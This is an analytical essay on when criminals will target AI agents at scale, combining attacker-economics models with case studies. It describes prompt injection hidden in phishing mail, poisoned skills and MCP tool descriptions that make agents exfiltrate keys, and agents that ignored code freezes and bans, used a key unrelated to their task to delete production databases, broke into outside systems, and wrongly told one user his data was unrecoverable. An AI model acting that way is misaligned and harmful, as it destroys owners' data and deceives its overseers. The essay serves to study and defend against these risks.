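In the fall of 2010, the security company Sophos saw one or two attacks a week on Macs and tens of thousands a day on Windows PCs, according to Fortune's *Is Mac under a virus attack* (2011). In *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, O'Donnell (2008) had tried to calculate when criminals would start to bother with Macs. Like Macs then, AI agents are now a small but growing group of targets next to a much larger one.

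Let m be the Macs' share of all computers and d the share of attacks that antivirus software on PCs stops. O'Donnell assumed that every PC has such software, that no Mac does, and that every infected computer is worth the same amount v. Attacking PCs then earns (1 − m)(1 − d)v for each computer in the world, and attacking Macs earns mv. Macs become the better target when

m > (1 − m)(1 − d), or equivalently m > (1 − d) / (2 − d)

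O'Donnell put d at 0.8, so the threshold is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%. In an April 2012 Forbes article that MacSurfer reproduces, Andy Greenberg states the equation in terms of the PCs' share and gets the equivalent 5/6.

The first big wave came early, in April 2012, when a program called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs. Macs then made up only about 11% of computers, according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012). O'Donnell told Greenberg that antivirus software had become better than he had assumed. The worst product in a test that March caught 93.1% of the samples, and with a detection rate of d = 0.93 the threshold falls to 6.5%.

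That explanation makes the model very hard to refute. Any detection rate above about 88% puts the threshold below 11%. The best product in the same test caught 99.7%, which would give a threshold of 0.3%, and criminals left Macs alone for years after their market share passed that level. WeLiveSecurity's *Mac musings* (2009) complained that O'Donnell was using game theory to justify an arbitrary figure. The equation isn't arbitrary, but its result depends so heavily on the detection rate, d, that it can't predict a date.

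It also leaves out the cost of switching, as O'Donnell acknowledged. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reported that criminals could buy ready-made malware for Windows but had to build their own tools to attack Macs. In May 2011, Krebs on Security (2011) described an early exception, a kit that its seller advertised as the first of its kind for Macs. Flashback followed eleven months later. One case proves little, but kits for attacking agents would be worth watching for because they could go on sale before there are many victims.

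Switching costs delay a move to a new platform, but competition between criminals encourages an earlier one. O'Donnell compares the two platforms as if a single attacker could have either one to himself. If ten gangs share the income from PCs, the only gang to move to Macs gains once m exceeds (1 − m)(1 − d) / 10. With d = 0.8, that is about 2%. Some gang should therefore move long before Macs reach 17%, provided that the new tools don't cost too much. This correction is important for forecasting the first wave because one gang is enough to start it.

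Arce (2016), in *Malware and Market Share*, objects that O'Donnell treats market share as fixed, although people may leave a platform that becomes dangerous. In Arce's model, the ratio of two platforms' market shares settles at the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities, so a platform where attacks succeed a quarter as often ends up with twice as many users. Shops could likewise disconnect their agents from the public inbox after the first bad losses, which might leave too few connected agents to interest criminals. Arce's objection probably applies more strongly to agents than it did to Macs, because disconnecting an agent takes minutes, while replacing a computer costs a thousand dollars.

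### Mail for people and mail for agents

The same comparison works for a criminal who sends mail to small shops and can aim it at either the owners or their agents. Let f be the share of the mail that agents read and can act on. The criminal succeeds with a share pₕ of the humans and a share pₐ of the agents, and each success is worth vₕ or vₐ to him. Mail aimed at people earns (1 − f)pₕvₕ, and mail aimed at agents earns f·pₐvₐ. The two are equal when

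f = pₕvₕ / (pₐvₐ + pₕvₕ)

Suppose that 3% of people fall for a malicious email and that a successful attack earns the same amount from a person as from an agent. If 1% of agents obey the email, agents become the better target once they read 75% of all email. If 10% obey it, they become the better target at 23%. The table below keeps the 3% for people and varies the other inputs. All the inputs are illustrative.

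| Share of agents that obey | A hijacked agent is worth a tenth as much as a tricked person | Worth the same | Worth ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 97% | 75% |
| 1% | 97% | 75% | 23% |
| 10% | 75% | 23% | 3% |
| 50% | 38% | 6% | 0.6% |

An attack's payoff matters as much as its success rate. A shop's agent that pays refunds immediately may be worth more to a thief than a person's password, which the thief still has to turn into money. The agent is worth much less if the shop caps refunds at $50.

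Real phishing data don't narrow this down much. If 2% of agents obey and the payoffs are equal, the 16% success rate for generic phishing in an experiment that Herley cites gives a break-even share of 89%. He also cites a real spam campaign in which about 4 mails in a million led to an infection, which gives a break-even share of 0.02%. The results differ mostly because the experiment's rate is the share of people who fell for the mail, while the campaign's rate is a share of all mail sent, including mail that nobody opened. Spam filters would also stop many of the mails aimed at agents, so a fair comparison between people and agents has to count only delivered mail. Both figures are also at least sixteen years old.

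The share of companies that use agents can be much higher than f, which only covers mail that an agent reads and can act on. If 40% of shops use agents, a quarter of those connect one to the public inbox, and those agents handle half of the mail there, then f is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5%. Only two of the twelve cells in the table are below 5%, so a criminal who had to choose between people and agents would usually keep writing to people.

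However, an attacker can choose where to attack. In some places agents read nearly everything, perhaps the bug reports of a software project that has handed them over to a coding agent. Such a place could pass the threshold for worthwhile attacks years before lamp shops do, even if the average across all inboxes stayed near zero.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that a criminal can target people and agents at the same time. Malware written for Windows did nothing on a Mac, but one email can carry a visible lure for the owner and an instruction for the agent hidden in white text. Adding the hidden text is therefore worthwhile as long as it brings in more money than it costs to add.

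Suppose that 100,000 mails get through to shops, agents read 1% of them, 1% of those agents obey, and each success is worth $50. The hidden text brings in

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × $50 = $500

If it costs $200 to write and test, it would pay for itself once agents read 0.4% of the mail. With the same success rates, the comparison between separate attacks gave a threshold of 75%.

The lure for people remains much more valuable. If 3% of the owners fall for it, it earns 99,000 × 0.03 × $50 = $148,500. The criminal therefore has to make sure the hidden text doesn't get his mail blocked. If it causes spam filters to stop one more mail in 500, he loses about $300, his entire profit from the agents.

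So the first injections for profit may well be added to ordinary phishing emails, at almost no cost. They would earn little at first, but they would show criminals how many agents read the emails and how many obey the injected instructions. Victims might not know whether the email had fooled them or their agent, so some of these cases would end up among the unexplained ones.

### First waves on earlier platforms

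Four older weaknesses give a rough idea of how long attackers take to exploit a weakness at scale and how they first make money from it. These four are a biased sample because people remember them for the waves of attacks that followed. Most weaknesses have no such delay to measure because nobody exploited them at scale.

| Weakness | Starting point | Large-scale attacks | Lag | First important way of making money |
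|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macros in Word documents | Concept virus, 1995 | Concept itself, then Melissa in 1999 | Months | Installing malware that steals bank logins, from about 2014 |
| SQL injection | Article in the hacker magazine Phrack, December 1998 | Large card theft in 2004, automated mass attacks in 2008 | 6 to 9 years | Selling stolen card data |
| Paid text messages on Android | First Android phone, October 2008 | First known case in August 2010, common by 2012 | 2 to 4 years | Charges on the victim's phone bill |
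| Default passwords on cameras and routers | Carna botnet, 2012 | Mirai, 2016 | 4 years | Attacks for hire and fake clicks on ads |

Word macros are small programs inside documents. The macro virus Concept only copied itself from one document to the next, and its code included a remark that this was enough to prove the author's point. Four years later, Melissa mailed itself to the first 50 people in each victim's address book. US prosecutors put the damage at more than $80 million, though the virus wasn't designed to make money. Someone forecasting attacks by their profits would have missed both viruses, yet they would have counted as a wave by the standard of 1,000 victims in 90 days. A prompt that copies itself between mail agents could produce the first wave in the same way, especially since the person who releases it needs no way of getting paid. The comparison is limited because Microsoft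 could switch macros off by default and most users hardly missed them, whereas an agent that ignored all the text it read would be useless.

SQL injection spread slowly among criminals at first. Almost six years passed between the article in Phrack and the intrusion that exposed about 40 million card numbers at CardSystems, a payment processor. Programs that search for vulnerable sites later made the attack easy. In a 2011 presentation on web attacks, Rachwald cited a hacker who boasted of using automation to find 5,012 vulnerable websites. Prompt injection got its name in September 2022. With the same delay, the first comparable theft would come in mid-2028, after the deadline at the end of 2027.

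The delay may be shorter this time because criminals now have established markets for stolen data and can use language models to write their tools, neither of which was available in 1998. Programmers also have no reliable fix for prompt injection, whereas they had one for SQL injection. On the other hand, a model may follow a planted instruction once and not follow it the next time, while an SQL injection that works on a website keeps working until somebody repairs the site.

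Criminals needed less time on Android because they reused an existing scheme. In 2006, a program called RedBrowser was already making older phones send expensive text messages to numbers that earned its makers a fee. The first known Android program of this kind appeared in 2010, disguised as a media player. The phone bill mattered more than the security weakness, because it let criminals charge the owner of any phone without needing a bank card. In 2012, Google added a warning before such messages were sent. Few agents have anything as universal as a phone bill. The nearest equivalent is the account that pays for the agent's model, and a thief who has the account's key can spend from it without manipulating the agent.

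Mirai infected several hundred thousand cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about 60 common combinations of username and password. This weakness was already well known. Four years earlier, an anonymous researcher had used it to take over 420,000 devices, known as the Carna botnet, for a survey of the internet. Mirai's makers made money by renting out the devices for attacks that overload websites and by using them to generate fake clicks on advertisements. The owners rarely noticed, because their devices kept working. AI servers that anyone can reach over the internet without a password closely resemble these devices. An agent that reads mail for a shop resembles them much less, because an attacker can't log in to it and can only send it instructions that it may not follow.

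## Damage agents do without an attacker

Rebholz's "rogue agents" can cause damage without a criminal's involvement. He labels them an "Operational Risk" and gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database, the live one a business runs on. This had already happened publicly six months before he wrote, and it happened again in February and April 2026. In all three cases, the owners described in detail what went wrong.

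### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from Replit. According to SaaStr, Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, so the agent could change live records while it worked on the app. Lemkin hadn't realized this. He had declared a code freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing, and had warned it eleven times in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands anyway, erasing 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

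The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked, as Jack Vanlightly recounts on his blog. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good. Within days, Replit announced that it would separate test databases from live ones.

SFist (2025) quotes the agent's statement that it had "panicked". A model generates such an explanation afterwards from the conversation text, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the commands. The shared database better explains why the commands did so much damage.

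The February case involved more human error. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course provider DataTalks.Club, wanted to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He used the coding agent Claude Code to operate Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it has built in a state file. Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that the agent had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

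On the evening of February 26, 2026, Grigorev started the job on a new computer and forgot that the state file was still on the old one. Without the file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to it. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, so Terraform's list of what it had built now included the whole course platform. The agent then wrote that it would be cleaner to delete the duplicates through Terraform, and ran the command that destroys everything on the list.

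Grigorev saw the message and didn't object, because the reasoning sounded logical. The command deleted the servers, the network, the automatic backups and the database, which held 2.5 years of students' work. AWS found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He was left with a day offline and a support contract that added about 10% to his cloud bill. He blames himself, and he no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

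Nobody approved the third deletion, which happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, was using an agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. The agent hit a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent looked for a key that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it also worked for everything else in the account. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

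The volume contained the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered all the data from backups it stores elsewhere, which took about an hour according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*. Crane writes that every Railway key was equally powerful. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower keys existed but admits that the steps for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious. Crane wrote in anger, after contacting lawyers, and Railway had customers to reassure, but they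 agree that the key in this incident could do far more than its job required.

All three owners got their data back, but they may not be typical. Lemkin and Crane had an audience on social media, and Crane reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had lost a volume in the same way. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee answered that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't show whether an agent was responsible or whether Railway could have found a copy.

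### Break-ins by AI companies' own agents

In 2026, agents run by AI companies also got into outside systems without authorization. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending retrieved non-public data from a government Medicare portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. It notified the government 83 days later, and the prime minister criticized the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In July, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. That figure comes from the research institute METR, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran their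 own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

These break-ins are further from Rebholz's forecast than the deleted databases are. He had in mind agents that misuse access their owners gave them, but OpenAI's agents got into systems they had not been given access to.

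### What the counts can show

Fortune (2026) reported in March that errors by coding agents were "starting to pile up". That could be true even if agents were becoming more reliable. If one task in a million ends in a serious deletion, ten million tasks produce ten deletions. If agents become five times as reliable but people give them a hundred times as much work, the number rises to 200. Calculating the error rate would require the number of tasks in which agents were able to delete something important, which lists of incidents don't include. Judging agents fairly would also require the rate at which people delete databases by mistake.

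The lists are unreliable about the size of the losses too. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that Grigorev lost the data but not that he got it back, although he had explained the recovery in his own post. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited to hear whether Railway could recover the data, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup. Adding up the losses in these summaries would give a total that is much too high.

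Incidents also differ too much in size for a simple count to be meaningful. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the Replit deletion as incident 1152, with five reports, and the database lists the Hugging Face break-in as incident 1604, with twelve. Each counts as one incident, although the first involved a single app and the second about 700 agents. The number of reports mostly reflects the amount of press coverage.

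Many mistakes probably never appear on any list. Vanlightly came across a second case a few days after Lemkin's: Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a man who was trying it out. Crane mentions a user who lost a dissertation while asking Cursor to find duplicate articles. People who lose private files have little reason to publish a post-mortem. Companies may have good reason not to, since their customers would learn that they gave an agent access to live data.

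Agents' mistakes would reach the size of a first wave if they had 1,000 victims within 90 days. The three deletions took place over 280 days, and a wave that continued at a steady rate for that long would have about 3,100 victims. Mistakes would therefore match a wave if there were roughly a thousand unreported victims for each of the three deletions. If the public record contains 30 comparable cases, about a hundred for each would be enough. Neither ratio seems impossible, given how many people use coding agents, so the published cases aren't enough to tell whether mistakes have already reached that size.

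The result also depends on who counts as a victim. PocketOS was one company, but every rental firm that lost its bookings that Saturday was harmed too. If those customers count, an agent that deleted the data of a software company with a thousand business customers would reach the threshold in seconds with a single mistake.

Mistakes are much less likely to have reached the other threshold, $100 million in unrecovered losses. The three owners got their data back, so their remaining losses were mostly working time and downtime. Crane also cites a $57,000 incident involving a deleted content management system. About 1,750 losses of that size within 90 days would add up to $100 million.

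### What a mistake says about attacks

Rebholz presents his list as the first attacks on AI systems, but its opening item isn't an attack. Mistakes don't belong in a ranking of attacks, but they show how much authority an attacker would gain. Nobody had given the PocketOS agent the key it used, but it could use any key it found on the computer. Someone who judged its authority from a list of its tools would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't access the live database. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system carried out the agent's request, just as it would have for a developer's script. It would presumably have done the same if a planted instruction had caused the request, or if a thief had copied the key. A thief would probably have copied the customer data before deleting anything, to sell it or demand a ransom.

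In these deletions, Lemkin's agent ignored a code freeze and Crane's ignored a ban on destructive commands, although nobody was trying to trick either agent. An attacker therefore has no reason to expect written rules like these to stop him. But the two cases don't show how often agents break their rules, because people don't write posts about the times an agent obeyed.

But wide authority doesn't make an agent easier for an attacker to control. In the lamp shop example, 10,000 malicious emails led to 20 bad refunds of $500 each, or $10,000. Suppose the agent then refunds a whole day's orders by accident, and the owner discovers that its payment key has no limit. If an attacker could use that key to take $20,000 per shop instead of $500, the expected loss would rise to $400,000, but the attack would still work on only 20 shops.

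This evidence doesn't favor the attacks that Rebholz expects over prompt injection. A poisoned package and a planted instruction can both misuse whatever authority the agent has. A thief who has taken over the owner's account may gain less from the agent's authority, because he can issue refunds himself. So if agents' mistakes show that they have more authority than their owners thought, that is a reason to worry somewhat more about prompt injection relative to stolen accounts, the opposite of Rebholz's ordering. The mistakes do support his advice to limit what agents can do instead of filtering what they read.

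Mistakes can also make later attacks less damaging, because the victims and their suppliers restrict the permissions that allowed the damage. Railway already had a 48-hour delay on deletions made by hand on its website, and after the PocketOS deletion it extended the delay to deletions requested by software. An attacker who obtained a similar key today would find it harder to destroy a Railway customer's data, but the delay wouldn't stop him from copying it.

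How much credit Rebholz deserves depends on whether he was forecasting attacks or damage from any cause. If he meant attacks, the deleted databases are not evidence either way, and his forecast should be judged only on supply-chain attacks and stolen accounts. If he meant damage from any cause, he was right that agents would keep destroying live data by mistake, but that was a fairly safe prediction after the Replit case, and there is no good evidence that such mistakes amount to a wave. If the mistakes count only as evidence of what attackers could do, they suggest that the first wave could cost companies more than they expect, whichever type of attack causes it.

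## Poisoned packages, extensions and skills

In the supply-chain attacks that Rebholz expects, a poisoned component can contain malicious code that runs without any help from a model, or only malicious instructions for the agent to carry out.

### Code that runs by itself

Suppose the lamp shop's developer wants the agent to track parcels and installs a free package that connects to the courier's system. An attack through that package takes four steps.

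1. The attacker gets the right to publish the package, perhaps by stealing its maintainer's password. Alternatively, he publishes his own package under a very similar name.
2. He uploads a release that does its normal job but also contains a few lines of his own.
3. The shop's computer downloads the newest release. Some installers run a setup script at this point. A Python package can also leave behind a small file ending in .pth, and Python runs the import lines in such files every time it starts, even if no program uses the package.
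4. The attacker's lines collect the keys stored on the computer and send them to his server.

None of this involves the model, so the attack would work just as well on an agent that never followed instructions in untrusted text.

Agents make it more likely that a computer picks up a poisoned release, because the software around them downloads components often. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server (a service that offers tools to agents) at the security company Corelight. An administrator had set it to run one fixed release, but the setting didn't fix the versions of the roughly 60 other packages the server needs. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 different sets of these packages. The computer had stored 19 builds of the same release, or about one every 44 hours.

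A poisoned release may be online for only minutes or hours before somebody notices. If it is up for three hours, a server that rebuilds every 44 hours has about a 7% chance of downloading it, compared with 0.03% for someone who installs the package once a year. Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers and found 23 whose recommended setup downloads packages from a public registry at every launch, installation or build.

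Corelight then froze five servers, so that each always ran the packages recorded on the day of installation. In two weeks they started 457 times with no change to their packages. But freezing also keeps out security fixes. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched.

### Instructions that the agent follows

A skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions and often scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have adopted it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a skill loads in three stages. When the agent starts, its software puts the name and a short description of every installed skill into the model's standing instructions. If a request seems to match a description, the model reads that skill's full text. It opens other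 files or runs scripts only if that text includes instructions to do so.

Suppose the owner of the lamp shop installs a skill for handling refunds. It includes a one-line instruction to send the shop's settings file to a certain address before each refund, "to verify the account". The settings file contains the payment key. The agent already has permission to read files and contact outside services, so it sends the file and then issues the refund, and the owner sees nothing unusual.

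In tool poisoning, an attacker can put the same line in the description of a tool that an MCP server offers. The application sends tool descriptions to the model with each request, so the model reads the line even if it never uses the tool. A skill's short description works the same way. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that a reviewer who skims the description and studies the body is focusing on the less dangerous part.

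They describe the underlying problem with two sets. Let A be everything the agent can do and D everything the skill declares it will do. The owner thinks he is approving D, but the skill can direct the agent to do anything in A, so the attacker can use any action in A \ D (everything in A that isn't in D). For a parcel-tracking skill, D might contain one action and A might contain thirty, including refunds. The approval applies to the skill's name rather than to one version of its text, so it still holds if the author later rewrites the skill.

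The size of A depends on the product. The same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's API but can have all the user's rights in Claude Code, where isolation is optional. Training models to rank the developer's instructions above text they find in documents helps less here, because the software gives a skill the same standing as the developer's own instructions.

A skill can also combine text and code. In December 2025, researchers at Cato Networks built one described as a tool for converting images to GIFs, but its script downloaded and ran ransomware. The model could not screen the script for malware because it receives only a script's output, not its code.

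### Why code scanners miss malicious text

A scanner for malicious packages checks for things that honest packages rarely do, such as running scrambled commands during installation. The line about the settings file does nothing like that, and an instruction to send files to a server would be normal in a backup skill. Malicious instructions like this can't be distinguished from legitimate ones without information about what the skill is for, and the only statement of that comes from the skill's author, who may be the attacker.

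The malicious text may not be in the skill itself. In June 2026, the security company AIR built a test skill that sent agents to a documentation page it controlled, then changed the page after the skill had passed review. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, among others. AIR, which sells products for this problem, says the skill reached 26,000 agents by its own count, but the method doesn't depend on that number.

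An attacker can also publish a harmless skill and make it malicious later. Orca Security examined a skills marketplace that scanned each skill when it was added and again only once it became popular. An attacker could change the skill between those scans, and the marketplace's update command would deliver the malicious version to everyone who had the old one.

Some newer scanners use a language model to interpret the instructions in a text. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, added one to its skills registry, ClawHub, along with daily rescans. Its makers warned that this is "not a silver bullet" (quoted in *SoK*, 2026). *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners' verdicts on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. At least one scanner must be wrong about each of those skills, but the comparison doesn't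 show which.

Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, runs each skill in a closed environment containing fake passwords and records what the agent does (Zenity, 2026). This can catch instructions that look harmless when read, but it would presumably miss a malicious skill that does nothing harmful during the test.

### From Amazon Q to Microsoft's agent framework

**Amazon Q, July 2025.** An outsider added an instruction to Amazon's coding extension telling its agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. The instruction came in through a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). Amazon then shipped it in an official release of the extension, which had more than 900,000 installations. Amazon said that a syntax error stopped the instruction from running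 and that no customer lost anything.

**Nx, August 2025.** Nx is a popular toolkit for building JavaScript software. Attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated build process to steal its publishing key, then uploaded poisoned releases that stayed online for about five hours. When someone installed one, the malware in it collected GitHub login tokens and other keys. It also looked for AI coding tools on the computer, started them with their permission prompts switched off, and told them to search the disk for cryptocurrency wallets and key files. The malware then posted everything it found in public GitHub repositories under the victims' names. The security company Wiz later counted 2,180 exposed accounts and 7,200 exposed repositories.

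In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Koi audited 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a campaign Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as tools such as wallet trackers and YouTube utilities, and their instructions told the user to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, which copies passwords and wallets. Criminals rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month, so one stolen wallet with $1,000 in it would cover a month's rent.

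The number of known malicious skills grew as people kept looking. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that Koi later raised its count to 824, while *ASTELD* (2026) attributes a count of more than 824 to Bitdefender. Li, Wu and colleagues cite the security company Antiy for 1,184 skills from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. These figures count uploaded skills. The number of victims remains unknown, because hundreds of skills from one account may never be installed, while a single popular skill can be used to steal from thousands of people.

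*ASTELD* calls ClawHavoc a new class of attack that works through natural language. That description doesn't fit Koi's findings well, because nearly all of the skills were designed to get a person to install ordinary malware. It fits bob-p2p better, a skill described in Briefly's *Autonomous AI Agents Provide New Class of Supply Chain Attack*. The skill contained instructions for agents to buy a worthless cryptocurrency and send payments through the attacker's servers. Its maker advertised it to other agents on Moltbook, a social network for them.

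**LiteLLM, March 2026.** Many companies run the LiteLLM package as an AI gateway, a server that passes requests to several model providers and stores the keys for them. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's build process, and they used it to obtain LiteLLM's publishing credentials. They then released two poisoned versions designed to steal cloud keys, passwords and wallets. One of the versions used a .pth file. LiteLLM had about 95 million downloads a month, but the poisoned versions were online for a few hours at most. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. "Affected" could mean that those companies lost data or only that they had installed the package.

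**A worm in June and copied skills in July 2026.** Help Net Security reports that in June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm appeared in packages with MCP-related names and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. Shai-Hulud spreads by publishing itself through the accounts of programmers it infects. This self-spreading is half of the disaster Willison predicted, but the worm doesn't need a prompt injection to start.

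The July campaign relied on instructions. Attackers copied real skills on the registry skills.sh, gave the copies almost identical names and kept them clean while people installed them. Then they added text telling agents to collect login keys and cloud credentials and send them off. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million installs, but The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports Zenity's caution that this figure counts downloads, not victims. The figure may also be inflated. Li, Wu and colleagues mention that researchers at Mitiga inflated the download count of their own test skill on the same registry in February.

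Still, if only one install in 1,700 was a real user whose keys the attackers got, there were 1,000 victims. The registry and GitHub removed the skills within twelve hours of Zenity's report, but that didn't remove copies already on people's computers.

**Microsoft's agent-framework, November 17, 2026.** Two poisoned releases of this official toolkit for building agents appeared 33 minutes apart, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). A .pth file ran the malware whenever Python started. The malware copied stored credentials and requested new ones from the cloud service, which victims can't cancel just by changing their passwords. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* adds that the real toolkit kept working while the malware ran, and that nobody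 has explained how the attacker gained publishing rights.

The package has 192,534 downloads a month. The Python registry blocked the first release before the second one appeared, so the first was available for less than 33 minutes. At the average rate, that comes to fewer than 150 downloads, and many of those would come from automated builds. The second release may have had more downloads. The security company StepSecurity found no confirmation that the cloud services had issued any of the new credentials, and there are no named victims in the reports.

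### Flagged, vulnerable and used against somebody

Surveys of agent components produce much larger numbers than these cases do, mainly because they count components that are flagged or vulnerable, whether or not anyone has used them against a victim. A component is flagged when a scanner or reviewer finds it suspicious. It is vulnerable when an attacker could abuse it, even if its author is honest.

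Such counts can differ widely even within one survey. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub, and found at least one critical problem in 534 of them (13.4%). Its reviewers confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious. But in the headline of its report, Snyk put the number of malicious payloads at 1,467, or 36.8% of the skills. *SoK* gives the same percentage as ClawHub's "malicious-skill rate", which is about 19 times the rate confirmed by hand.

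Another company, Straiker, found 71 overtly malicious skills among 3,505, or 2.0%, very close to Snyk's result. Koi found 341 among 2,857, or 12%. Differences in the data could explain the gap without anyone having made a mistake. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which reports the same 76 cases as Snyk, removed duplicates, and ClawHavoc consisted largely of near-copies. The registry also changed from week to week as attackers uploaded skills and moderators deleted them.

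Between July and October 2026, Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components across two package registries, MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the flagged MCP servers contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code on installation or import. Among flagged skills, the shares were 26% and 0%, so a scanner that looked only for code running at installation would have caught none of them.

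But these percentages are shares of the skills Ox Security had already flagged, so they can't show how common malicious skills are. The study also found instructions to send data out in 44% of the flagged skills. Only 26% fell under injection or tool poisoning, so at least 18% had instructions to send data out without falling under either category. Some of those may be skills meant to send data somewhere.

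When Ox Security first saw the MCP servers, 82% of them (presumably of the flagged ones) were already malicious, which is evidence against the idea that attackers usually begin with a clean version. The skills.sh attackers may have been unusually patient, or patient attackers may be harder to catch.

Li, Wu and colleagues cite two larger surveys of skills, and both measure vulnerability. Liu and colleagues scanned 42,447 skills and found at least one weakness in 26.1% of them. The weaknesses fell into 14 patterns, including injection and excessive permissions. AIR scanned 142,836 skills and found that 17,822, about one in eight, get instructions from outside sources their users have no reason to trust. Those skills have been installed 6.7 million times in total. An attacker who took over the sources might reach those installations, though most of the sources are probably harmless today.

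Vulnerable MCP servers are common too, partly because agents choose them. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) covers a Glow Labs study of coding sessions in which an abandoned server came up. In 98% of those sessions, the agent had apparently remembered the server's name from its training data. Because the study included only such sessions, it doesn't show how often agents choose abandoned servers. Abandoned servers have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. One has a flaw that lets a planted instruction run any command on the computer, though nobody has yet seen an attacker use it.

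### Which of these were attacks on agents

Several of these attacks would have gone much the same way if the victims had been building software unrelated to AI. Under the forecast's rules, a case counts only if the attacker used an agent or took something that belonged to one, and only if the harm would have been clearly smaller otherwise.

| Case | What the agent contributed | Attack on agents? |
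|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | It was supposed to do the deleting | Yes, but with no confirmed harm |
| Nx | It searched the disk for wallets and keys | Partly, since the malware stole login tokens without it |
| ClawHavoc | It gave users a reason to visit the registry, and its keys were part of the haul | Only where the loss came from the agent's keys |
| LiteLLM | Its model keys were there to steal | Only where the thief took or used those keys |
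| Shai-Hulud variant | Its keys were a target | Yes, where it got them |
| Copied skills on skills.sh | It collected the credentials and sent them off | Yes, with an unknown number of victims |
| Microsoft's agent-framework | Nothing, apart from any keys of its own on the computer | Mostly no |

Nx is the hardest case to classify. It has the best evidence of harm, with 2,180 exposed accounts against a threshold of 1,000 victims. If the attacker used AI tools for some of the stealing from at least 46% of those accounts, the case meets the requirement that an agent was used against 1,000 victims. But most of the account owners would have lost their login tokens even without the AI tools, so the case probably fails the other half of the test. Counting it would date the first wave to August 2025, more than four months before Rebholz published his forecast.

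The skills.sh campaign is a stronger candidate for the first large wave. It took place after the forecast, it lasted less than 90 days, and the agents themselves stole the keys. But there is no count of the people whose keys were stolen. If that count reached 1,000, the wave would count in Rebholz's favor because the victims had installed the skills, even though the attack depended on models following instructions in a stranger's text.

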